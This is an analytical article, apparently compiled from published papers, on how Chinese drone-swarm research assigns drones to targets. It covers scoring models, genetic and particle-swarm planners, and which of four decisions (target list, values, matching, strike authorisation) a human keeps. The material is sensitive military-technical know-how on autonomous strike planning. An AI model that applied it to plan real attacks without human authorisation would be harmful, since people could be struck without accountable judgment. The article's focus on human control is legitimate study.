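# Target assignment algorithms in Chinese drone swarm research and the place of the human decision

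## The assignment problem and the Chinese literature on it

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that exchange information while carrying out a mission together. Target assignment means deciding which drone acts against which target. It is part of the wider problem of task allocation, which covers every job the drones may have to divide among themselves, such as searching an area, attacking what they find there and assessing the damage. Since the early 2010s, researchers at Chinese universities, defence institutes and military academies have published many algorithms for both problems.

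Most drones still depend on a human operator for flight control (Tian, Lin and colleagues, *UAVs Meet LLMs*, 2025), but a swarm of several dozen aircraft can hardly have a pilot for each. This creates demand for algorithms that take over some of the decisions. Before an attack, a person or software must settle the target list (the set of objects that the algorithm may assign), the value of each target, which drone takes it, and strike authorisation (permission to attack a target already assigned). The published designs differ in which of these a person settles.

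### Why the problem is hard

If three drones face two targets and each drone can take at most one, each drone has three options: the first target, the second, or neither. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 plans, few enough to check by hand. For $n$ drones and $m$ targets, the count is $(m+1)^n$. *Autonomous Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* (Jiang, Ma and Xue, 2025) gives the same formula for its own model. Ten drones and ten targets allow about 26 billion plans. Thirty drones and forty targets allow about $2.4 \times 10^{48}$, and a computer checking a billion plans per second would need close to $10^{32}$ years to check them all.

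Jiang and colleagues call the search for the best plan NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check, and nobody has found one. They infer this from the size and complexity of the search space, but a large search space does not by itself make a problem hard. Ten drones and ten targets allow 3.6 million one-to-one pairings, yet the Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing without checking them all. The difficulty comes from the conditions that a mission adds. A drone that visits several targets needs a route, and each stop changes how far it must fly to the next. Some targets need several drones at once, so the value of sending one depends on which others are sent.

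Most authors settle for a good plan they can find quickly. In Jiang and colleagues' method, a drone changes target whenever doing so raises the total score, until no single drone can raise it further by changing. They acknowledge that this plan may not be the best overall, so the algorithm then forces two drones to swap targets and searches again from there.

### The basic model

Nearly all the designs start from the same piece of mathematics. For each drone $i$ and target $j$ there is a variable $x_{ij}$, equal to 1 if the drone takes the target and 0 if it does not, and a score $s_{ij}$ for that pair. The algorithm looks for the values of $x_{ij}$ that give

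$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j} x_{ij} \le C_i, \qquad \sum_{i} x_{ij} \le K_j, \qquad x_{ij}\in\{0,1\}.$$

The sum on the left is the objective function, which the algorithm maximises, or minimises if it is a cost function. $C_i$ limits how many targets drone $i$ may take, usually because it carries limited weapons or fuel. $K_j$ limits how many drones may go to target $j$.

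Matching pairs drones with targets so that the total score is as high as possible, which can mean sending a drone to a target other than its best one. Suppose drone A scores 9 against the first target and 8 against the second, drone B scores 8 and 2, and each target may receive only one drone. Sending A to the first target leaves B with the second, for a total of 11. Sending A to the second target and B to the first gives 16.

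The parts of the model vary from paper to paper. In *Multi-UAV Collaborative Search and Attack Mission Decision-Making in Unknown Environments*, a target's score is the same whichever drone attacks it. The constraints are limits on distances and angles, with no term for permission to strike. *Multi-UAV Reconnaissance Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Targets* has the same 0/1 variable but minimises a cost, because its aim is to cover the important sites first on the shortest total flight. In *CC-OPI*, Liu and Zhang (2026) give priority to completing as many tasks as possible, and only then to the earliest arrivals.

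The limits on tasks per drone and drones per task also vary between papers. Liu and Zhang allow several tasks per drone but only one drone per task. Jiang and colleagues allow each drone at most one task, but several drones can share a task and form what they call a coalition. A simulated strike in *UAV Swarm Mission Planning in Dynamic Environment Using Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm* requires both several tasks per drone and several drones per task. Its 30 drones carry 4 weapons each, and each of its 40 targets takes 3 weapons to destroy. The drones carry exactly the 120 weapons needed, so losing a single drone before it fires leaves at least two targets standing.

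The model takes the target list and the scores as given. *A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information* places mission planning third among four stages of swarm combat, after situation assessment and the inference of the enemy's intent and before the choice of manoeuvres. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a score based on an error in the first two stages from a correct one.

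### Detect, attack, assess

A strike on one target usually involves several jobs. In the 30-drone scenario, every target requires 5 seconds of reconnaissance, a 2-second strike and 5 seconds of evaluation, in that order, and different drones may do each part. The mission is suppression of enemy air defences, in which the attacker destroys or disables radars and missile batteries. *Primate-Inspired Cooperation Emergence and Strategy Generation in Heterogeneous Robot Swarm* calls jobs linked in this way "coupling tasks" and treats any plan that breaks the constraints as infeasible, whatever its score.

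The order of the tasks makes assignment harder because an armed drone cannot strike until another drone with a sensor has finished, so the time of the strike depends on the other drone's route. Two drones can also block each other permanently if A waits at the first target for B to identify it while B waits at the second target for A. *Review of research on multi-UAV collaborative mission planning method* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2014 paper by Deng, Yu and Mei on assignment that avoids such deadlocks.

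Jiang and colleagues add a different kind of time limit, giving each task an earliest start time and a latest one, after which the task is void. A task's value falls until work begins, which happens only when the last member of the coalition has arrived.

Strike authorisation, where a design has it, would naturally fall between detection and attack. The 30-drone scenario specifies no step there.

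### Where the computing happens, and when

In a centralised algorithm, one computer, on the ground or aboard one aircraft, computes the plan for all the drones. In a distributed algorithm, each drone computes its own part of the plan and resolves conflicts by exchanging messages with its neighbours. Both can use the same objective function. *Multi-UAV Collaborative Search and Attack Mission Decision-Making in Unknown Environments* first sets out a centralised model and then breaks it up, assuming that every drone can make independent decisions.

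How much a swarm loses by distributing assignment among its drones depends heavily on how well they can communicate by radio. Liu and Zhang define their objective for a controller that knows the position of every drone and task, but they call that optimum unattainable in practice. They consider a disaster area where drones can communicate only within 250 metres. The swarm splits into disconnected groups, and drones in different groups may set off for the same casualty. Liu and Zhang therefore let the drones negotiate while they fly, instead of settling every assignment first. In simulation, the drones completed about 80 per cent of the tasks, roughly 20 percentage points more than under older methods that plan before flying, but they sent more messages and made some unnecessary trips.

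Calling an algorithm "centralized" or "distributed" does not indicate whether a person approves its decisions. A central computer can produce a plan that no commander reads, while a distributed swarm can be set to wait for a commander's permission before every attack.

The other division is by timing. Pre-assignment is the plan made before the mission or before contact, based on what the planners already know. Reassignment changes that plan during the mission, after a loss, a fault or a new target. *A Two-Stage Distributed Task Assignment Algorithm Based on Contract Net Protocol* lists target movement and drone damage as typical triggers. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a task that needs five units of a resource. Drone 1 brings two units and drone 2 brings three. When drone 2 fails, drone 3, which has four units, replaces it.

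Designers often use different methods for the two phases because the time available differs so much. Gu and Tang (2021), in *Multi-heterogeneous UAV task planning based on bacterial foraging algorithm*, make the first plan with a search procedure modelled on feeding bacteria and switch to bidding among the drones after a crash. Jiang and colleagues keep their scoring formula for reassignment but replace the exact energy cost of a flight with the straight-line distance, purely for speed. A person who wants to read the plan usually has a better chance before take-off, but not always. *Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration for Multi-Agent Systems in Dynamic Environments* assumes a battlefield where the command structure may break down, and has the combat units form their own groups and bid for tasks from the start.

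### How the surveys sort the methods

*Review on UAV swarm task allocation technology* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first divides task allocation methods into two groups by where the computation takes place, then subdivides each group.

| Class in Bi and colleagues | How it works | Drawbacks they list | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised, exact optimisation | Build a mathematical model and solve it | Heavy load on the control centre; poor at complex, random or changing situations | Exhaustive search, graph methods, dynamic programming, branch and bound |
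| Centralised, heuristic | Trade solution quality against computing time | Results vary by chance; depends on a fixed control centre | Genetic algorithms, particle swarm optimisation |
| Distributed, top-down | Break the task into subtasks over which drones negotiate | High demands on communication | Market mechanisms, distributed Markov decision processes, distributed constraint optimisation |
| Distributed, bottom-up | Let a group plan arise from each drone's local reactions | None | Self-organisation, response thresholds, ant colony methods |

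If the plan arises from local reactions during the flight, a supervisor has no complete plan to inspect beforehand. That is a serious drawback for anyone concerned with human control, and it is missing from the last row, where the cell is empty.

Jia and Wang (2021), in *Research review of UAV swarm mission planning method*, divide the field into top-down planning, based on logic and rules, and bottom-up planning, in which order emerges from the swarm. A genetic algorithm on a ground computer and an auction among drones would presumably both count as top-down here, although Bi and colleagues put them in separate categories. Zhai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Research review of task allocation for unmanned swarm based on market*, cover only market mechanisms, which they divide into auctions and contract nets. In a contract net, a manager announces a task, others bid and the manager awards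 it. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2022) organise *A Survey of UAV Swarm Task Allocation* around coalitions.

The surveys differ in their assessment of market methods. Zhai and colleagues write that these methods need little computation and place few restrictions on the network's size and layout, while Bi and colleagues list communication as the weak point of the class that includes market methods. Both can be right, since an auction may run on almost any network as long as the messages arrive. Liu and Zhang's simulations suggest that communication matters more than the network's size or layout.

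None of these schemes classifies designs by which decisions a person makes. The abstract by Bi and colleagues lists four open problems: general models, better pre-assignment, faster reassignment in emergencies, and the coordination of large mixed fleets whose routes and tasks depend on each other. It does not list the division of work between operator and software.

### Who writes it, and who pays

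Much of the literature appears in a few Chinese engineering journals. *Systems Engineering and Electronics* published the surveys by Jia and Wang, by Bi and colleagues, and by Wang and colleagues. The reference lists also often include papers from *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, *Control and Decision* and *Acta Automatica Sinica*, and sometimes from plainly military titles such as *Fire Control & Command Control*. Many of the same groups also publish in English.

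The research comes from both civilian universities and the armed forces. *Review on UAV swarm task allocation technology* comes from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. So does *Distributed Grouping Cooperative Dynamic Task Assignment Method of UAV Swarm*, by Qin, Zhang and colleagues, which deals with swarms that scout and attack in subgroups. Jiang and colleagues are at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Duan Haibin's group at Beihang University in Beijing models swarms on wolf packs, work cited by Jia and Wang and also by Bi and colleagues. Zhai and colleagues are at the command and control college of the Army Engineering University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and Wang Jianfeng, co-author of the 2021 survey, wrote a thesis on the subject at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Some teams span institutions, such as Li, Li and colleagues,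 who wrote *Survey on Collaborative Task Assignment for Heterogeneous UAVs* and come from Beijing University of Technology and the Beijing Jinghang Research Institute of Computing and Communication.

Funding lines are a weak guide to a paper's purpose. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge a defence science and technology innovation project, which makes the military connection clear. Jiang and colleagues list the National Natural Science Foundation, the Jiangsu provincial foundation, an education ministry programme, central university funds and a key laboratory for intelligent control in space. Yet in their introduction they refer to "mosaic warfare", a concept from the US defence research agency DARPA, and the drones in their model carry attack resources. American thinking is also visible in the survey by Bi and colleagues, whose first four references are all to documents of the US Air Force,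 the Pentagon or the Naval Postgraduate School.

The same mathematics can be used for different missions. Jiang and colleagues use one formula for both attack and rescue, which they group together as jobs that use up something the drone carries. Liu and Zhang use the same 0/1 variable to assign deliveries of medicine and food to trapped people, and a monitoring task needs only a sensor in place of the payload. An algorithm published for rescue could therefore assign weapons if its labels and scores were changed, and a paper about "targets" may describe only photography.

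Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation. The 30-drone strike is typical: the targets stand still at random points on a flat area, and all are listed before the run begins. Such a simulation can show that an algorithm finds a consistent plan in a reasonable time, but not whether the targets were identified correctly. Results are also hard to compare between papers, because researchers choose their own scenarios and rival methods. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the testing of unmanned swarms and found unclear measures, vague standards and outdated techniques. A completion rate of 90 per cent in one paper therefore does not necessarily indicate a better algorithm than a rate of 80 per cent in another.

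## Four decisions inside target assignment

*Overview on Task Allocation Methods for Cooperative Multi-target Attack* (2023) argues for autonomous attack on the grounds that drones directed by ground commanders adapt poorly to an uncertain battlefield and struggle against targets that manoeuvre. But a commander can direct a drone by naming the objects it may attack, by ranking them, by choosing which drone goes where, or by giving permission to fire. Naming the targets the evening before does not delay the attack, while a drone waiting for permission over a bad radio link may lose its target. The question of who assigns the targets therefore needs a separate answer for each decision, and the paper's argument supports automating some of them much better than others.

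### What each decision settles

Add to the basic model's 0/1 variable $x_{ij}$ a symbol $L$ for the target list, $v_j$ for the value of target $j$, and $a_j$, which equals 1 once a person or a program has given permission to attack $j$. In a design that contains all four decisions, drone $i$ attacks target $j$ only if

$$j \in L, \qquad x_{ij}=1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_j=1.$$

Whoever draws up the target list fixes $L$. An object outside $L$ has no column in the table of scores, so the algorithm cannot send a drone to it, however close or dangerous it is. Whoever sets the target values fixes the $v_j$ and the weights that balance importance against distance, risk or delay. Matching fixes the $x_{ij}$, and strike authorisation fixes the $a_j$.

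The value $v_j$ does not appear in the condition because it has an effect only through the matching. A person who sets values may well determine which attacks happen without ever ordering one.

The list and the authorisation are separate decisions, though they are easy to confuse because both are a kind of permission. A radar station can stay on the list all day while a commander refuses every request to strike it, for example because an ambulance has parked beside it. Authorisation also gives less power than matching. Someone who can only refuse can stop every attack but cannot redirect a drone, because the software picks the next target after each refusal.

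### Holding one decision without the rest

A person can make any one of the four decisions while software does everything else. If an intelligence officer enters twelve radar sites before take-off, and the software scores them by threat, pairs them with drones and lets each drone fire on arrival, the officer chooses only the list of targets. If a staff officer decides that a missile launcher counts five times as much as a lorry, and the drones then search, classify what they find, pair themselves with targets and attack, the officer sets only the values. An operator who drags drones across a map onto targets that the software has found and ranked decides only the matching, provided the drones fire by themselves once in range. If the software finds, ranks and matches the targets but shows each one to a person and waits for a yes or no, that person decides only whether to authorise the attack.

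In *Dynamic Coalition Task Allocation of Heterogeneous Multiple Agents*, Li Xiangmin, Tang Jiayu and colleagues (2020) object to an earlier method in which a commander adjusts the allocation manually. They say it takes too long and needs a reliable link to the drones. Their own model, developed mostly by researchers at the PLA's Naval Aviation University, also has no $a_j$. Two of the nine tasks in their main simulation require scouts to examine a site before an armed drone attacks it. In both, the attack starts exactly ten minutes after the scouting does, the shortest gap the model allows. Ten minutes might be enough for a person to look at the pictures, but the model has no variable for that person's decision.

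### Where the target list comes from

The fullest description of a target list is in *Design of operational test schemes for unmanned swarms based on mission reliability*, by Wang Jingyu, Jiang Ping and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Defense Technology. It sets out a plan for testing a swarm over an area of 16 by 20 kilometres. Its target table has three entries: a command post, a base and a warehouse. Prior intelligence supplies the number of targets, their types and their rough positions. The command post, for instance, lies somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 metres from the swarm's starting point. Scout drones go in first, and one-way attack drones follow. The paper does not mention who in the intelligence chain added the three targets, or whether anyone approved them.

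Other tables contain less. Li Xiangmin and colleagues give each of their nine ground targets a position, a time window and a type of job, but do not describe the object itself. *A Unified Modeling Method of UAVs Cooperative Target Assignment by Complex Multi-constraint Conditions* (Zhao Ming, Su Xiaohong and colleagues, 2012) lists only three coordinates, a grade and a place in the order of attack for each target. Nobody can check from such a table whether an entry belongs on the list, because it does not record what the object is.

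*Multi-UAVs task assignment method considering expected destruction probability of target* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses a target list that no one writes beforehand. In its defensive scenario, the defender detects a number of incoming targets at a certain moment, and all of them go on the list. That is reasonable for a defender under attack, since anything flying in is presumably hostile. The same rule applied over a town would list every vehicle the sensors detected.

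### Where the values come from

Li Xiangmin and colleagues assign a reward to each type of job. Scouting a site and then striking it earns 300 points, while an attack or a reconnaissance alone earns 200. The reward doesn't depend on the target, so scouting and striking a headquarters would earn the same 300 points as scouting and striking a shed. The reward shrinks exponentially the later the drones begin, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty for the distance flown. The difference in points may reflect only the number of drones each job needs, rather than its importance. A scout-and-strike job needs three drones and the other jobs need two, so every job earns 100 points per drone.

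The table by Wang Jingyu and colleagues has the opposite gap, listing types of target but no value for any of them. Their algorithm is designed to raise the reliability of the whole mission while keeping the cost down, and it calculates the reliability of the strike by multiplying together the chances of success against each target. With a chance of 0.9 against each of the three, the product is about 0.73. The formula treats the targets alike, so a poor chance against the warehouse lowers the result as much as an equally poor chance against the command post. Their final plan sends 17 attack drones to the command post, 7 to the base and 15 to the warehouse. This split can only come from distances, defences and the way the search procedure happened to run, so it doesn't show that the warehouse matters twice as much as the base.

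Zhao Ming and colleagues, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, give each target an importance grade from 1 to 4. The algorithm multiplies the distance a drone must fly to a target by the target's grade and minimises the total, so one kilometre flown towards a grade-4 target adds as much to the total as four flown towards a grade-1 target. This keeps trips to important targets short. Each target must receive at least one drone, so a low grade never spares a target from attack. If the algorithm could leave targets out, it would tend to drop the important ones first, because they add the most to the total. The paper also says that higher-grade targets should come first, but in the test with eight drones and eight targets, a separate table of orderings puts a grade-1 target before a grade-3 one. The paper does not explain why.

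Zhou and colleagues use a single number for a target's value and its threat, and draw it at random between 500 and 1,000. No target is then worth more than twice as much as another, so their results show little about how the method would treat one vital target among many trivial ones.

Their design also contains a rule that can override the values. To spread the drones evenly, a factor in the objective function drops to zero for any target that already has a weapon while others have none. In a test with 60 scouts, 60 attack drones and 60 targets, the plan without this factor left targets 10 and 30 unattacked. With it, the algorithm moved drones from targets 6 and 11 to 10 and 30. This put two more targets under attack and lowered the total score by 0.1 per cent, from 37,230 to 37,193. Even if a planner had set all 60 values personally, the designers would have made that choice when they wrote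 the rule.

Equating value with threat works less well when the drones are the attackers. A warehouse poses no threat to aircraft, but destroying it may matter a great deal. *A comprehensive air-ground target attackability value ranking based on comprehensive weighting* nevertheless derives the strike value of both air and ground targets from the threat they pose, and does so for drones that attack autonomously. Such threat scores typically start from geometry, such as a target's distance, closing speed and heading, which software can compute in flight. The remaining decision is how much weight to give each criterion.

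The paper combines two common methods for weighting the criteria. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare the criteria in pairs. If they judge distance three times as important as speed, and there are no other criteria, distance gets a weight of 0.75 and speed 0.25. Entropy weighting uses no experts and gives a criterion more weight the more the targets differ on it. If all the targets fly at the same speed, speed gets no weight. A target's value therefore depends on which other targets are on the list, since adding one fast target changes the weight of speed for all of them. The evidence in the abstract that the method works is a ranking that agrees with the conventional one. Human judgement thus enters twice, in the pairwise comparisons and as the standard for checking the result.

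People can also state their judgement as a preference between options. *Threat Assessment of Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Formation Based on QABC-IFMADM Algorithm* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) assumes a decision-maker who already favours some options, and uses an optimisation procedure to find weights that reconcile this preference with the measured data. A further step is to infer the weights from a pilot's actual choices.

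A value set by a person can change during the mission. In *Target weight calculation based on fuzzy analytic hierarchy process and image-comparison damage assessment*, Peng, Liu and colleagues use a variant of the expert method to set the weights for the first round of a swarm attack. They then compare images to assess the damage from earlier strikes and update the weights accordingly. If the software misreads a damaged building as intact, the next round may go to the wrong place even though the experts' weights were sound.

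The values are even harder to locate in a trained network. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Method for Collaborative Target Assignment Against Heterogeneous UAV Swarms* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward, and the resulting policy assigns interceptors to an incoming swarm. Whoever wrote the reward chose the values, probably long before the engagement. An officer can change a weight in a formula and see the new plan a second later, but changing the reward usually means training the network again.

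### How a weight chooses the target

Suppose drones D1 and D2 face targets T1, T2 and T3, and each drone takes a different target. The targets have importance 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Their distances, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 from D1 and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 from D2. T1 is therefore the most important target and also the farthest from both drones. Each pair scores

$$s_{ij} = w \times \text{importance}_j - (1-w)\times \text{distance}_{ij},$$

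where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. With $w = 0.7$, sending D1 to T2 scores $0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.29$, and sending D2 to T1 scores $0.7 \times 0.9 - 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, for a total of 0.65. There are only six possible plans:

| D1 goes to | D2 goes to | Total, w = 0.3 | Total, w = 0.65 | Total, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | T2 | −0.42 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| T1 | T3 | −0.24 | **0.53** | 0.64 |
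| T2 | T1 | −0.35 | 0.525 | **0.65** |
| T2 | T3 | **0.06** | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| T3 | T1 | −0.45 | 0.425 | 0.55 |
| T3 | T2 | −0.22 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

At a weight of 0.7 the drones attack T1 and T2, and at 0.3 they attack T2 and T3. The target list, importance figures, positions and matching method are the same in both runs, so the weight alone decides whether the drones attack T1 or T3. Between 0.6 and about 0.67, they attack both T1 and T3 but not T2. If drones may also stay behind, as the basic model allows, a weight below 0.2 makes every score negative and no drone attacks.

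Changing a target's importance figure can have the same effect. With $w$ still at 0.7, lowering T1's importance from 0.9 to 0.7 makes T2 and T3 the best pair.

The choice of units can also change the best plan. Suppose $w$ is 0.55, which favours T2 and T3. If an engineer then doubles the divisor applied to all distances, halving their values, the best plan switches to T1 and T2. Zhao Ming and colleagues include a factor of this kind in their formula to bring flight time to the same order of magnitude as distance. The factor also determines how much a minute counts against a kilometre.

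Some designs avoid a single weight by computing several plans. In the example, three of the six are worth considering, because for each one, no other plan has at least as much importance for less distance, or more importance for no extra distance. These three, the winners in the table, form what engineers call the Pareto front, and someone still has to pick one. *Multi-UAV Cooperative Target Assignment Based on Improved NSGA-III Algorithm* (Wang Shuangyu, Shen Qingmao and colleagues, 2024) uses a relatively best solution from the front as the strike plan. Zhou and colleagues leave more to people. A planner sets the probability of destruction at which a target needs no further drones, runs the algorithm at several settings, and offers the decision-maker the resulting plans. With 80 targets, raising the setting from 0.85 to 0.95 increased the total score by about 11 per cent but used more drones.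 Because the decision-maker compares finished plans, they have a say in both the matching and the trade-off behind it.

### Fifty targets for ten drones

A commander who reviews a list of 50 targets, approves them all and sends out ten drones has clearly decided which targets may be attacked. Whether the commander has also chosen which ones the swarm will attack depends on how many targets each drone can attack.

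If the drones are one-way weapons with one target each, they can attack at most ten of the 50. There are more than ten billion ways to choose ten targets from 50, and the target values and the matching determine which ten are attacked. The commander who approved the list has ruled out every target not on it, but doesn't know whether target 37, for example, will be attacked. If each drone can instead visit several targets, and the model requires a visit to every one, as Zhao Ming and colleagues do when targets outnumber drones, approving the list means that all 50 will be visited. The commander's approval then decides much more than in the first case, and software decides only which drone goes where and in what order.

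Whether the commander has also given strike authorisation depends on what the approval meant. If it meant "these are valid targets", each $a_j$ is still open for a later decision, but if it meant "you may attack any of these", it set all 50 of the $a_j$ to 1 at once, before anyone knows which targets the drones will reach or what will be next to them by then. A design should specify which meaning applies, because the list looks the same either way.

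### Approving only a search area

Suppose the commander draws a box on a map and orders the swarm to attack the military targets inside it. This order limits the list $L$ but doesn't specify what is on it. $L$ is whatever the drones detect in the box and their software classifies as a target, so nobody knows its length beforehand. How much control the commander has over the list depends on the place. Drawing a box around a lone warship on the open sea is nearly the same as naming the ship, but in a town the list depends mostly on how the software classifies what the drones detect.

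The trial that Wang Jingyu and colleagues plan falls in between. The drones search an area, but intelligence has already established that it contains one command post, one base and one warehouse, so somebody could notice if a fourth object turned up. When the drones are given only a box to search, there is no expected number of objects to compare against.

The values also have to be set by class or through a formula if a person wants a say in them, because nobody has seen the individual objects yet. A misclassified object then gets the wrong value. If the drones need no further permission, drawing the box also authorises every strike inside it. The commander with the 50 targets saw an entry for each object that might be hit, but here the first person to look at a target may be the one who assesses the damage after the strike.

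## Central planning by genetic, particle-swarm and related algorithms

For a small swarm, a central planner can find the best matching for all the drones and prove it is optimal. For larger swarms, most authors use a heuristic, a search procedure that usually finds a good plan but doesn't show how far it is from the best one.

### Where exact methods run out

Suppose three drones have to attack four targets, no drone can take more than two, and the aim is the lowest total distance. The table gives the distances in kilometres. To keep the example small, the distance to a target doesn't depend on where the drone has been before.

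| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| D2 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| D3 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Exhaustive search calculates the total distance for all 81 ways of giving each target a drone. Branch and bound is also exact but skips most of them. Suppose the best plan so far totals 100 km. Sending D3 to T1 takes 50 km, and the other three targets take at least 20, 20 and 30 km whichever drones go, so all 27 plans that send D3 to T1 total at least 120 km and the method skips them. Integer programming applies a general solver to the 0/1 model. The solver usually gets its bounds by first allowing fractions, such as half a drone on each of two targets.

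Branch and bound can skip few plans when its bounds are loose, and the bounds get looser once the effort needed for a target depends on the route. In their survey of methods for mixed fleets, Li and colleagues describe a model that includes the direction of arrival, because a fixed-wing drone cannot turn on the spot. With 10 targets and 36 possible headings, there are 360 ways to arrive at a target, and with 10 drones there are about 133,000 possible flight legs. The model needs nearly four million 0/1 variables, one for each combination of leg, drone and type of task. They conclude that integer programming, branch and bound and tree search cannot find the best plan for large problems in a reasonable time.

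### A genetic algorithm

Genetic algorithms, which John Holland developed at the University of Michigan, imitate breeding. The program writes each plan as a string. In the example, the string 1-2-2-1 sends drone 1 to the first and last targets and drone 2 to the two in between, for a total distance of 140 km. The program fills a first generation with random strings and scores each one. Another string, 2-2-3-3, has a total distance of 100 km.

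Strings with good scores are more likely to become parents. In crossover, the program cuts two parents at the same place and swaps their ends. Cutting these two in the middle produces 1-2-3-3, which totals 80 km and is the best possible plan. It also produces 2-2-2-1, which totals 160 km and gives drone 2 three targets, one more than it can take.

When a plan breaks a rule, the program can discard it, repair it by moving a target to another drone, or apply a penalty to its score. A penalized plan can still be chosen if it scores well enough on other measures. That may be tolerable for a preferred arrival time, but if a designer coded a ban on flying over a village as a penalty, the program could send a drone over the village whenever avoiding it required a long enough detour.

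Mutation then changes a few numbers at random. Most mutations make a good plan worse, but crossover only recombines what is already in the strings. If no string in the first generation had a 1 in second place, the search could never try drone 1 on the second target without mutation.

The program repeats these steps each generation. *Multigene and Improved Anti-Collision RRT\* Algorithms for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Task Allocation*, which deals with air taxis and monitoring flights, gives two stopping conditions, reaching a maximum number of rounds or finding the optimal scheme. A heuristic normally cannot recognise the optimal scheme, so in practice the search ends when it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

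Real missions need longer codes. The air-taxi design represents a plan as a table with one column per task and rows for the type of task, its place in the order, the drone, the time and the energy used. *Target-bundled genetic algorithm for multi-unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative task assignment*, by Xu, Long and colleagues, bundles the reconnaissance, attack and verification of each target. Li and colleagues also describe a 2019 method by Tian and Wang that uses several types of gene to avoid deadlocks.

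Scoring a plan also takes more work. For a suppression mission in *Cooperative Task Assignment of a Heterogeneous Multi-UAV System* (2020), from Harbin Engineering University, the program must build a flyable path for every drone in every plan before it can score the path lengths. Each path consists of straight lines and arcs no tighter than the drone can turn.

Few papers describe who enters the targets encoded in these strings. Li and colleagues report that human supervisors or "external agents" designate the targets in an influential genetic algorithm that Shima and Schumacher presented at an American aerospace conference in 2005. The external agents could presumably include software.

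People also choose the settings of the search, such as how often strings mutate, usually by trial and error. *LLMGA*, from the Harbin Institute of Technology, instead uses a large language model to adjust the crossover and mutation rates based on a summary of the current plans. In the experiments, this improved the plans for drone target assignment. It automates an engineer's work rather than a commander's, since the language model does not set the target list or the values.

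### A particle swarm

Kennedy and Eberhart introduced particle swarm optimisation in 1995, taking the idea from the way birds and fish look for food. The name is confusing in drone research because the "swarm" is a set of candidate plans in a computer's memory, not the group of aircraft. Two hundred particles can plan for 20 drones, and the number of particles stays the same if a drone is shot down.

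Each particle $k$ has a position $x_k$, which is a list of numbers that the program translates into a plan, and a velocity $v_k$, which is the change it will make next. The program remembers the best plan that this particle has found, $p_k$, and the best that any particle has found, $g$. In every round it computes

$$v_k \leftarrow \omega v_k + c_1 r_1 (p_k - x_k) + c_2 r_2 (g - x_k), \qquad x_k \leftarrow x_k + v_k.$$

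The first term keeps the particle moving as before, the second pulls it back towards the best plan it has found, and the third pulls it towards the best plan any particle has found. The constants $\omega$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the strength of the three terms, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1.

For example, the number for target T3 in one particle might be 1.2, which rounds to drone 1. The corresponding number is 1.8 in the particle's own best plan and 3.0 in the best plan overall, and the velocity is 0.4. If $\omega$ is 0.5 and both products $c_1r_1$ and $c_2r_2$ equal 0.5, the new velocity is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.4. The position becomes 2.6, which rounds to 3, so the plan now sends drone 3 to T3. The program then scores the new plan and updates either best plan if the new one is better. It stops under the same kind of rule as a genetic algorithm.

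Particle-swarm algorithms have trouble with assignment problems because drone numbers are only labels. A particle moving from drone 1 to drone 3 may stop at drone 2, which could be at the far end of the map. Designers therefore change the update rule, often by borrowing crossover from genetic algorithms.

Li and colleagues rate particle swarms as suitable for large problems but low in reliability, and genetic algorithms as highly reliable but suited to problems of moderate size. They rate both "weak" for real-time use. These ratings are rough. The survey's table lists the genetic algorithm's convergence as fast, while its text lists slow convergence as one of the algorithm's faults.

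The survey by Bi and colleagues also covers methods named after ants, wolves, whales and fruit flies. Military academies publish such methods too. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Naval University of Engineering in Wuhan plan reconnaissance flights with one in *A two-stage multi-population wolf pack algorithm for task allocation*. Most of these methods keep a population of plans and score it, but they differ in how they alter it. The animal names don't show where the computing happens. Bi and colleagues list ant colony methods as distributed, but a single computer can simulate the whole colony.

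### Why the answer is a set of plans

A planner usually cares about more than one quantity, and one solution is to add them up with weights. *An adaptive memetic algorithm for multi-UAV cooperative task assignment* combines total flight distance, the longest completion time and a cost-effectiveness ratio into a single score. This produces one plan, and whoever set the weights has made the trade-off without seeing how much of one quantity was given up for another. Multi-objective search keeps the quantities separate and returns the whole Pareto front, which is the set of plans that cannot be improved on one quantity without getting worse on another.

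Suppose a search turns up four plans:

| Plan | Total distance | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 km | 60 min |
| B | 430 km | 42 min |
| C | 600 km | 40 min |
| D | 450 km | 62 min |

Plan D can be ruled out because A is both shorter and faster. Distance and time alone don't determine which of A, B and C is best, but most people would probably choose B. Moving from A to B adds 30 km and saves 18 minutes, while moving from B to C adds another 170 km and saves only two more minutes. Engineers call a plan like B a knee point, after the bend in the curve.

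NSGA-II, a common method for finding the front, sorts the plans into ranks. Plans that no other plan beats come first, followed by those that only first-rank plans beat, and so on. Within a rank, it first selects plans with few close neighbours, so that the final set covers the whole range instead of clustering around one plan. *Multi-UAV Reconnaissance Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Targets* uses a density function for the same purpose and stores the best plans found so far in an archive.

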